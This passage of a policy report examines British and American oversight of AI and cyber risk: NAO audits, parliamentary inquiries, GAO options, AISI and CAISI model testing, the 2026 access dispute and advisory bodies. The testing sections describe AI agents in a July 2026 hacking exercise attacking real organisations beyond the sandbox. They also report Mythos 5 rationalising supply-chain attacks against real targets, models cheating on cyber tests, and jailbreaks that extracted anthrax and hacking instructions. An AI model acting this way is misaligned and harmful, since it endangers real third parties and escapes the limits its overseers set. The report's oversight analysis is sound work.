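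In July, the government accepted the committee's recommendation to report back after a year on whether the gap had grown or shrunk, and set a target date of autumn 2026 (HM Treasury, *Treasury Minutes*, 2025). It promised a plan by winter 2025 for carrying out the 2022 strategy, and a statement by spring 2026 of how many vacancies its central schemes would fill. It had also put the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in charge of protecting public-sector computers, a job the Cabinet Office had done until June, and said the change would strengthen the work.

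In May 2026 the head of DSIT wrote to the Public Accounts Committee to revise the dates for five recommendations from a separate inquiry into the government's use of AI. The department now expected to finish measuring its old technology in autumn 2026. The committee's summary of the correspondence, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), attributes the delays to limited resources and reorganisation.

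Meanwhile, the number of incidents the NCSC classed as "nationally significant" rose from 89 in the year to August 2024 to 204 in the year to September 2025, according to a speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*. That rise came before the surge in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026, so defenders were already stretched when the surge began. In its November 2026 warning about critical infrastructure, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI could exploit.

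Testimony from an official suggests little progress since the audit. Michael Brunton-Spall, a deputy director at the Government Cyber Unit, told a Lords committee that the public sector faced "critically high" risks and had "extremely low levels of resilience" (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). His testimony is not a measurement comparable to the 2024 one, but an official has little reason to make the government's position sound worse than it is.

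### Peers and MPs on wider preparations

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee, which heard Brunton-Spall, published *Are we ready?* (2026) on 16 November. The committee says the government appears "complacent" and the country is "underprepared". It mainly criticises officials for planning for one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, when several could happen together or trigger each other. DIGIT's *Are We Unprepared For Major Cyber Disruption?* (2026) gives the committee's example of a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services at once.

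An AI agent attacking shared cloud computers could cause the same kind of cascade, and departments with reasonable plans of their own might still compete for the same engineers. However, AI is a small part of the inquiry, which also covers antibiotics, food shops and television signals. The committee cites the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, on AI "supercharging" risks from hacking to biological weapons. Its main proposal on AI is a national programme to train specialists.

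The House of Lords National Resilience Committee wants one Cabinet minister whose only job is resilience, an annual statement to Parliament from the Prime Minister, and a legal duty on companies and public bodies to run regular stress tests. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) also calls for wider cyber regulation and better-funded regulators. The stress-test duty would be particularly useful to auditors, because they could check whether each organisation had run a test and fixed what went wrong.

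Peers were also unhappy with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They considered it useful but limited in scope, and it leaves out most of the public sector. In October the Lords defeated the government in two votes on the bill, Martin reports. One was for regular reviews of whether the law was fit for purpose, and the other was for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cybersecurity. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

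The Cabinet Office thanked the committee and said that involving local, regional and national bodies was "exactly what this government is doing". That does not answer the complaint about complacency, though "complacent" is a political judgement that an auditor could not test. The committee had a stronger case when it asked the government to publish how well it meets NATO's seven baseline requirements for civil preparedness, which Britain accepted in 2016. If ministers agree, outsiders will be able to compare the results with a known standard.

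MPs appear to share the peers' concern. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, surveyed them and found that 51% thought the country was failing to keep pace with cyber risks. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 47% considered it unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure. NCC Group sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in politicians worrying about these risks.

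NCC Group questioned a representative sample of 100 MPs for an earlier poll, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *MPs*. With a sample of that size, a result near 50% could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction, so neither November figure would reliably show a majority. The poll is evidence that MPs were paying attention to cyberattacks, but they have no special knowledge of whether a power station would withstand one.

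### Planning on paper before COVID-19

The pandemic is the most damaging British example of plans that did not work. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) is a transcript of a Lords debate on an earlier committee's inquiry into how the state prepares for disasters. The official in charge of civil emergencies had told that committee that other governments saw Britain's risk assessment as a "gold standard". Officials expected influenza, and peers had heard that a coronavirus might kill up to 100 people. By the time of the debate, the death toll was about 211,000, according to the transcript.

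The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, came to a similar view in its first report in July 2024. It found that Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was designed for influenza, and that the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Officials had also held exercises without learning enough from them. The Inquiry called the structures for emergency planning "labyrinthine in their complexity", in a passage that Baroness Coussins, who chaired the 2026 Lords committee, has quoted.

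Britain therefore had a risk register, a strategy and a programme of exercises. An assessor who only counted them, as international comparisons of AI governance tend to do, would have rated Britain well.

The Inquiry recommended an independent statutory body to advise governments on emergencies and assess how well prepared they were. The government responded in January 2025 but did not commit to creating one. It did adopt the Inquiry's recommendation for a national pandemic exercise, which became Pegasus.

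Ministers had already turned down a similar idea. The earlier Lords committee wanted an office for preparedness and resilience, and the UK Government replied that it agreed with the "spirit" of the report. In the January 2023 debate, a minister confirmed that the government had chosen not to establish a new body, and instead offered a forum with more outside experts and an annual statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament). In July 2026, a peer again asked for an independent body to monitor preparedness, modelled on the Climate Change Committee, which would be "marking the Government's homework" (Westminster Brief).

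Parliament already has the NAO, which has examined flooding, extreme weather and cyberattacks, but the NAO covers one subject at a time and then moves on. Its cyber audit came three years into the strategy, when little time was left to meet the 2025 target. A body whose only job was preparedness could have asked for figures every year, though ministers might have ignored those too. Another reasonable objection is that a new body could add to the confusion. The National Resilience Committee found dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected to the others.

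### An American assessment without a standard

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does for the US Congress roughly what the NAO does for Parliament, and much of its work is checking whether agencies have met their duties. In an earlier audit of federal AI use, GAO found that 10 of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, such as listing the AI they used. Another 12 had met some, and one was exempt. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that four departments and agencies systematically collect lessons from buying AI, and all four agreed.

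GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 20 November, is a technology assessment, a type of report in which GAO explains a subject and offers options. GAO staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a meeting of experts over several days.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that AI has mostly magnified traditional attacks. In February 2026, for instance, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. GAO also sees a newer trend in which AI agents carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. In June, attackers used agents to test malicious code against different security products until it escaped detection.

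AI also helps defenders, because it can search source code for flaws and quickly sift large amounts of network data. But GAO's experts knew of no widely accepted way to evaluate the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI, and the National Academies found the same. The experts also complained of fragmented regulation, too little data sharing and a shortage of people with AI skills. GAO adds that the government is "still not operating at a pace commensurate with" cyber threats.

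The assessment groups its 16 policy options under four goals:

| Goal | Examples of options |
|---|---|
| Better guidance and practice | Harmonise cybersecurity requirements; share more information on threats; apply the basics more consistently |
| Research | Expand environments for testing AI; study how to manage the identities of AI agents |
| Control of AI security tools | Require a person to approve consequential actions; keep a predictable fallback in case the AI fails; check AI output before and during use |
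| Workforce | Keep up current security skills; add expertise in AI |

Some of these options conflict. Requiring a person to approve every important action makes it harder to trick an AI defender into shutting down a hospital's network, but it also gives an attacker working at machine speed more time. The case for a fallback is stronger, because an organisation that can still do the job by hand or with simple rule-based tools is safer whether its AI breaks down, misbehaves or is compromised by an intruder.

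GAO calls the options a menu, so agencies don't have to say whether they accept them, and there is no deadline for carrying them out. The options mainly concern defenders' own tools and skills, and none specifically addresses the theft of a frontier model or an agent that escapes from its developer. To audit readiness for those events, auditors would need a requirement to check against, such as a reporting deadline or a named agency that must be able to reach every developer at night.

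### The Commons inquiry into AI

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance in October 2026. At the first session, on 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to that evidence and described how they work with the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI appeared on the third and final panel, with senior officials.

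Questioning the witnesses in this order was sensible because the industry knows more than its overseers, and each panel could correct the one before. The employees had seen internal practice but no longer had access to it, while the companies had access but also had a reason to reassure people.

In UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, says officials admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". He also describes "disarray" among the companies over what the rules should be. Byrne is an interested party because he heads a new inquiry that needs attention, but his account of the officials' evidence fits the AI minister's statement to Parliament the day before, in which the minister spoke of "first steps".

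The inquiry will stay open as individual pieces of work finish, whereas committees normally collect written evidence, publish a report and move on to another subject. MPs plan to issue narrow calls for evidence, time their interventions to affect decisions, and track what ministers and companies have promised. They will also compare the proposed cyber security rules with witnesses' evidence on safety testing and incident reporting.

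That gives Britain something like a regular review of AI security, run by people ministers cannot dismiss. The committee still depends on what witnesses choose to tell it about unreleased models, and it cannot order a department to act. The NAO could show that the government had missed its own target for cyber defence, but MPs cannot yet do the same for loss of control because ministers have not set a target for it.

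## The record of government AI testing institutes

Auditors and MPs cannot examine unreleased AI models themselves, so they depend on government bodies that can. Britain's AISI and the United States' CAISI test frontier models, but they need the companies' permission. Decisions in Washington weakened both institutes in 2026.

### How a government tests a model

Neither country has a law that makes a developer hand over a model, so testing starts with an agreement in which a company lets the testers use a new model, ideally while there is still time to change it. The annual report of AISI's parent department, DSIT (2026), records access agreements with the major frontier developers.

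Testers need to use models with fewer restrictions than customers do. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* explains that in cyber tests, AISI gives models access to the open internet and disables some of their safety filters. These tests show what an attacker could do after getting past the filters. However, AISI receives no information about how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

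The institutes also test models for dangerous abilities. In one exercise run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. By May 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI could do it much faster. Such results need careful reading. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber abilities. It has also found that models can solve harder tasks with more computing power, so a low score may only mean that the testers stopped too early.

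Other specialists look for weak safeguards. When a New York Times reporter visited, four of them were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused at first, but complied after they used a program to send it thousands of prompts. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A safeguard that holds for six hours against experts would stop many amateurs but not a determined group. AISI also checks whether a model misbehaves, for instance by sabotaging safety research, when nobody is attacking it.

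The testers report faults to the company, which tries to fix them and tells AISI what it has done. AISI publishes some of its findings and shares others only with certain government agencies and companies. Ministers may learn from AISI that a model is dangerous, but AISI has no regulatory power, so the company still decides whether to release the model.

### What AISI has achieved

By spring 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT. The government has backed it with £360 million. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to join. Recruiting them is an achievement for a government that struggles to fill ordinary cyber security posts.

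The number of faults the AI Security Institute (AISI) has found is less exact. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put it at dozens, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in March only that it was "a large number" (Parallel Parliament). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that its testers had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. As safeguards improved, the time the testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, as Computer Weekly reports.

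AISI's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 shows how useful a testing institute can be. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced it, so ministers and banks could compare the company's dramatic claims with an independent check. The technology secretary said many countries wanted to learn from AISI after this work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

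Testing institutes have difficulty keeping up with new models, though. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. Once models can complete a test, it no longer shows how much better the next model is.

#### An accident during testing

Testing can cause harm. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and disclosed it a week later.

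Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations to find out why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that the real target relies on. They report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in the simulations, the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

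AISI disclosed its accident much faster than OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion. But a government laboratory that gives powerful hacking agents internet access creates some of the danger it studies. In October AISI described new security measures and said that work remained. Governments that want to copy AISI will have to pay for secure test systems as well as testers.

### The access dispute of September 2026

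At the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to US organisations only. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the company bypassed the institute (AISI) for the first time. OpenAI let AISI test its new Astra model in the same week.

On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic launched three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both firms not to share them with AISI until US authorities had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story. A senior US official said the administration wanted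 to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

The American position is partly reasonable, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can find them in US government computers, and each additional tester is another place it could leak from. But AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so excluding AISI also makes it more likely that faults will reach American users.

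On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain had spent the intervening weeks in talks with the companies and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, the time since the press had reported the request. By then, more than a month had passed since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

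The reversal permitted British access but did not guarantee it. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, had warned that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms.

### Does voluntary access work?

The voluntary system had worked well until September. In August, Sandle of Reuters quoted Narayan as saying that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had the same access. Companies benefit from cooperating because they get skilled testers for free and can tell customers that a government has examined the model.

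One weakness, which the September dispute exposed, is that access lasts only as long as both the companies and the US government are willing. By then the American side of the arrangement was hardly voluntary. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the Trump administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

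A more basic weakness is that institutes do their main checks just before release. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was an experimental model OpenAI was using internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also still being tested. An institute that first sees a model shortly before its release may be too late to prevent such incidents, however good its testers are.

AISI's published totals also don't show how long it had to test each model or whether its findings ever made a company delay a release. The British government has learned a great deal from voluntary access to models before their release, but there is much less public evidence that this access has changed when, or whether, companies released them.

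### Would a legal power secure it?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models, and that only legislation could change this. The minister, Narayan, told Reuters that the government would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public, but did not say how the government would decide whether that had happened.

A British law could make testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. That would help if a company itself chose to refuse access. It probably would not have helped in September, because the obstacle was the US government. An American company given contradictory orders by the two governments would probably obey its own, which had already used export controls to keep foreigners from using some Anthropic models. The company could release its model later in Britain, or not at all.

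Britain regained access in October through talks, without a new law, and a law could not have guaranteed it. The claim that only legal powers would secure access is therefore wrong for Britain, but it is more convincing for the United States, where Congress could bind the companies directly and no foreign government could stop them from complying. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, but the Commission could not fine companies for refusing until August 2026, so there is little experience with this power yet.

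A better argument for a British law than the September dispute is that it could require information companies have not volunteered, such as how they trained a model or what their internal models can do. But companies under compulsion may send lawyers and provide only the minimum, whereas AISI's red team currently benefits from engineers who answer questions and report back on repairs.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

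AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and AISI published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times reported that the directors warned that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

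Burnham read other passages of the letter to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were equally unsure whether AI could ever build more capable AI without any human involvement. The Straits Times attributes a stronger claim to the letter, that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript those are Burnham's own words.

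The letter carries weight because the directors who wrote it run one of the few bodies that regularly get access to frontier models before release. It is their expert judgement rather than a test result, and they were frank about their uncertainty.

It also received an unusually quick response. Within a day, the Prime Minister quoted it in Parliament, had it published and called for independent experts to check developers, perhaps from inside their laboratories. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham is also offering AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation.

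But this advice was welcome, because Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of Britain's G20 agenda, and the letter helped to explain why. A harder test would be a letter advising ministers to oppose the release of a model that British businesses were eager to use. AISI is a directorate of DSIT, which also promotes AI investment, and ministers have no duty to publish or answer its advice.

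### Are the testers too close to the companies?

AISI recruits from AI companies, and some of its staff regard the job as a "tour of duty" in government, so they may want to return to the industry. It has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold the stake after joining AISI. An institute also has an obvious reason to soften its criticism of a company's current model if it needs the company's permission to see the next one.

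AISI has published findings that reflect badly on AI companies. On 28 September, four days after the press reported the White House's request to withhold models, AISI announced that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. In October it published the investigation of Mythos 5, which was also unflattering. These publications suggest that fear of losing access did not make AISI lenient with companies, since any such effect should have appeared that autumn.

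The White House's request is a more likely reason for Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 than retaliation for AISI's criticism of Mythos 5 over the July incident, because the request also applied to OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that the company did not explain the decision or link it to AISI's findings.

Bias could still affect the work that AISI keeps private, and nobody outside the institute can check whether it does. Companies can also influence what the public learns from other evaluators. Liam Byrne, the MP whose committee is investigating AI safety, told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

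Testers' closeness to AI companies might also make them more alarmed. Burnham said the government's intervention had come out of conversations with AISI and with leaders of the AI companies, some of whom were worried about the pace. Many people in both groups have worked together and read the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions. They may still be right, but the overlap is a reason for ministers to consult some experts who have never worked for an AI developer.

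### CAISI and the June order

CAISI does similar work with much less money. It was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. The British figure of £360 million covers several years, so comparing the two directly exaggerates the gap. In 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation in Washington, made a fairer comparison in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which put CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of AISI's.

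In late 2024 the American institute and AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Horizon notes that CAISI has also evaluated foreign models, including the Chinese DeepSeek V4. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was behind the leading closed American models in hacking. FAS calls CAISI's evaluations rigorous and says they have earned the trust of industry and government. FAS has a reason to praise CAISI because it wants the institute to have a bigger budget, but AISI's willingness to put its name to joint results also supports FAS's assessment.

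The June order gave the director of the NSA the final decision on which models count as "covered" and gave CAISI's parent agency a consulting role. Horizon reports that this surprised some people, given CAISI's experience, and that there was talk of moving some of CAISI's evaluations to the NSA. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that CAISI was still testing models after the order, but it had lost the chance to lead the test that determines which models the government asks to see early.

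### A civilian agency or the NSA?

The NSA has some of the US government's best technical cyber specialists. It also spies on foreign hackers, so it can judge whether a model would let them do something new. A civilian tester might be alarmed that a model can break into a certain kind of router, not knowing that several foreign intelligence services already do so every week. The NSA's director also commands the military's cyber forces and is responsible for securing classified networks, and so can act immediately on a worrying result.

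Keeping tests and detailed results secret has advantages too. A company cannot train its model to do well, or deliberately badly, on a test it has never seen. Attackers who read detailed results could learn which methods work.

The case for a civilian agency rests on openness. Outside scientists can find mistakes in a method that CAISI publishes, and companies can check that it treats them alike. Foreign governments can use its results and help produce them, as Britain has done. CAISI also has a mandate to evaluate biological risks, which the hacking benchmark does not cover. The NSA has a conflict of interest, because its work includes breaking into foreign computers. A model that hacks unusually well is both a danger to the country and a useful tool for the agency, and outsiders could not tell which consideration had influenced its decision.

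The public cannot tell whether the NSA tests models well because the benchmark and its results are secret. But a government can draw on both civilian and intelligence expertise. Britain's AISI belongs to a civilian department, publishes much of its work and employs people from the intelligence services. Its former interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. In the United States, the NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations, according to Horizon.

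It would make the most sense for CAISI to lead and publish what it safely can, while the NSA adds classified hacking tests. Biological and nuclear tests may need a different partner. Horizon suggests the Department of Energy's national laboratories, three of which design nuclear weapons and have both classified facilities and expertise in weapons of mass destruction.

### Proposals for independent assessment

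FAS has also published a proposal to keep the June order's secret test but have someone other than the NSA run it. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. No outside expert could catch the agency's mistakes, so a harmless model might be delayed or a dangerous one released without safeguards. FAS adds that companies may not volunteer for a test they cannot see or check for fairness.

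The work would go to federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These are non-profit institutions that do research for the government under contracts restricting their outside work. The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon assigns it to a suitable centre.
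3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full records.
4. It reports whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls short of it or is "undetermined".
5. The NSA's director makes the final decision with that report in hand.

FAS estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards. The "undetermined" option is a good idea, because testers under pressure for a clear answer might otherwise hide their doubts. The centres would be independent of AI companies, which would not fund them, but less independent of the government, because the Pentagon would fund them and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They would therefore be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

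In the same proposal, FAS calls for published criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. It cites a partnership that CISA founded in 2021 without clear membership rules. The first members were mostly large technology and security companies, and CISA's advisers later told it to be more transparent. With published criteria, a small water company could at least see whether it qualified.

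FAS earlier proposed a more ambitious plan for an enlarged "CAISI+", which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Some tests require a model's weights, which foreign spies would want to steal, so part of the money would pay for computers secure enough to hold them. The director could send warnings straight to the president and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. Congress would authorise the body for five years at first, and GAO would review it after three.

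The FAS plan comes close to a standing policy process, but it would not require the president to respond to the warnings. FAS also wants the government to study whether it needs legal powers over access to models, which suggests that more money alone would not be enough. CAISI's budget was $10 million when FAS published the plan and about the same a year later.

### Countries without frontier companies

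Ten other countries have founded institutes like AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Most of these countries have no frontier developer. If only Britain and the United States have early access to nearly all Western frontier models, as Narayan said in August, the other institutes mostly get access to new models when everyone else does.

Australia's AI Safety Institute signed an agreement with AISI in May 2026 to collaborate on good practice in evaluation and share research findings. The agreement saves a small institute from developing its own methods and gives Australian ministers experts who can explain foreign test results. But it does not require OpenAI to tell Australia anything. The institute may also have too little capacity to evaluate models itself, and it has been asked to reconsider that capacity since the Medicare intrusion.

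The institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2025, members jointly tested how well AI agents resist leaking sensitive information and being used for fraud or cyberattacks. In July 2026, they met in Seoul to work on shared good practices for evaluations. Several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Shared methods help institutes compare results across countries, and they make it harder for a company to dismiss an unfavorable finding as one government's mistake.

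Some useful testing doesn't require early access, because anyone can download an open-weight model and examine it without asking its developer. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An Australian official who reads AISI's results on today's closed models can therefore reasonably estimate what criminals will be able to run on their own computers about half a year later.

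## Advisory panels, taskforces and cabinet committees

After a test, a minister still has to decide what to do about the result. Suppose AISI finds that a new model can break into the software that hospital pharmacies use. Somebody has to find out how many hospitals run that software and take the problem to a person with authority over them, along with options such as warning the hospitals, paying for emergency repairs or asking the developer to delay the release. Months later, somebody should check that the hospitals made the repairs. Testers can do little of this. In Australia, the technical staff who read OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal understood the flaw, but for several days they told nobody responsible for AI policy.

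Governments use several kinds of advisory body to get technical findings to the people who make decisions. A small unit may work beside the head of government, or a temporary commission may study the subject and disband. Outsiders may give advice while keeping their jobs. Groups of scientists may assess the evidence and leave policy choices to politicians.

### Units beside the Prime Minister

Andy Burnham created an AI Taskforce in July 2026, soon after he became Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, as the taskforce's chair. *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (Saran, 2026) reports that he had recently stepped down as science minister.

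The taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who leads it and attends Cabinet. Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister, so a warning can reach Burnham without passing through a department. Burnham also decided to move AISI from the science department, which his government abolished, into the same central office. At the end of November, AISI's website still listed it under the old department.

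The government modelled the AI Taskforce on the Vaccines Taskforce, which secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The Vaccines Taskforce had one urgent goal, and its progress was easy to measure in doses. The AI Taskforce has to direct the government's whole AI strategy, speed up the use of AI in public services and promote growth. Its stated remit does not mention attacks or loss of control, though Narayan spoke of securing the country at its launch. A unit that ministers judge by how quickly hospitals adopt AI has a reason to play down findings that would slow adoption.

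Two months later, Jade Leung became the taskforce's security adviser as well as Vice-Chair of AISI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had been the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, so she knew the institute's tests first-hand. She gave up those full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. Britain was then in a dispute with Washington over AISI's access to American models, and the government had not named a new adviser to the Prime Minister. An arrangement that relies so heavily on one person can weaken suddenly, even when nobody is at fault.

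Advisers may also leave for the companies they advised on. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, accepted a job with Anthropic in 2026 but intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what would prevent ARIA's commercial secrets from reaching Anthropic, but did not accuse Clifford of misusing information.

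On 30 November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers who make decisions on behalf of the whole Cabinet, and those decisions bind every department. Unlike the taskforce, this committee could therefore overrule, for example, a business minister who opposes a reporting duty that the security minister wants. The Prime Minister's Office says the committee's two aims are to "unlock the opportunities of AI" and to manage AI safely.

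The committee could help with the split responsibilities that made earlier plans vague. Burnham had reason to hurry. In the exchange that Byrne published, he told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. But ministers normally keep committee papers confidential, so the public may never learn what advice the committee received or rejected. The next Prime Minister could also abolish the committee on their first day in office.

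### A commission with a closing date

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act for 2019. Congress appointed 12 of the commission's 15 members, the defence secretary two and the commerce secretary one, according to HSToday. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. NSCAI's *The Final Report* describes the commission's task as recommending ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security, which overlaps with preparing for AI emergencies but is a different task.

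How much of the commission's advice became law depends on what is counted. The commission counted more than 19 of its recommendations in the defence act for 2021, according to Leishman (2021), *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*. Congress passed that act before the final report came out, so those recommendations came from earlier reports. Schmidt later estimated, at an event recorded in FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), that something like two-thirds of the legislation the commission had drafted was in the annual defence acts. This was a rough estimate of his own success, and it covers only advice that staff had turned into draft laws, not all the recommendations in a report of more than 750 pages.

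Even so, NSCAI's record is good for a commission. A friend who had written a doctorate on commissions told Schmidt that most of them fail because people admire the report but don't act on it. NSCAI's staff therefore wrote the legislation themselves, which saved members of Congress the work. Some people who had worked for the commission later took government jobs, where they could argue for its ideas.

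The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which advised on cybersecurity at about the same time, copied the method and had four sitting legislators among its members. Its co-chair, Representative Mike Gallagher, warned that passing a law does not ensure that the government carries it out. Congress had required the government to hold a national cyber exercise and to plan how the economy would keep running after an attack, but Gallagher said in 2023 that neither had happened "in a meaningful sense".

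NSCAI had about six months between its final report and its closure to promote its recommendations, according to Defense Daily. It closed on 1 October 2021. Congress created a partial duty to respond, which applied to one department. It required reports and briefings on the commission's recommendations for the Pentagon, including what each resulting activity would cost (AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, in a database of AI laws).

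When OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months after the commission closed, no official body had the job of revising the commission's advice. At the 2023 event, Schmidt and Gallagher joked that each would run another commission if the other did, and Schmidt added, "we're not done, right?"

Most of the team carried on, but with private money. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* reports that a Schmidt family fund paid for a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The commission's executive director became the new group's chief executive, and other staff moved there too. Schmidt was also investing in AI, including in the defence start-up Rebellion Defense. A spokesperson promised that lawyers would watch for conflicts of interest. The experts kept working together, but their funder now had a stake in the policies they would recommend, and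 Congress no longer decided what they studied.

### Outside advisers and their investments

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology advises the White House, though most of its members work elsewhere. On 25 March 2026, President Trump named 13 members, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Oracle's Larry Ellison and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). He left out Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

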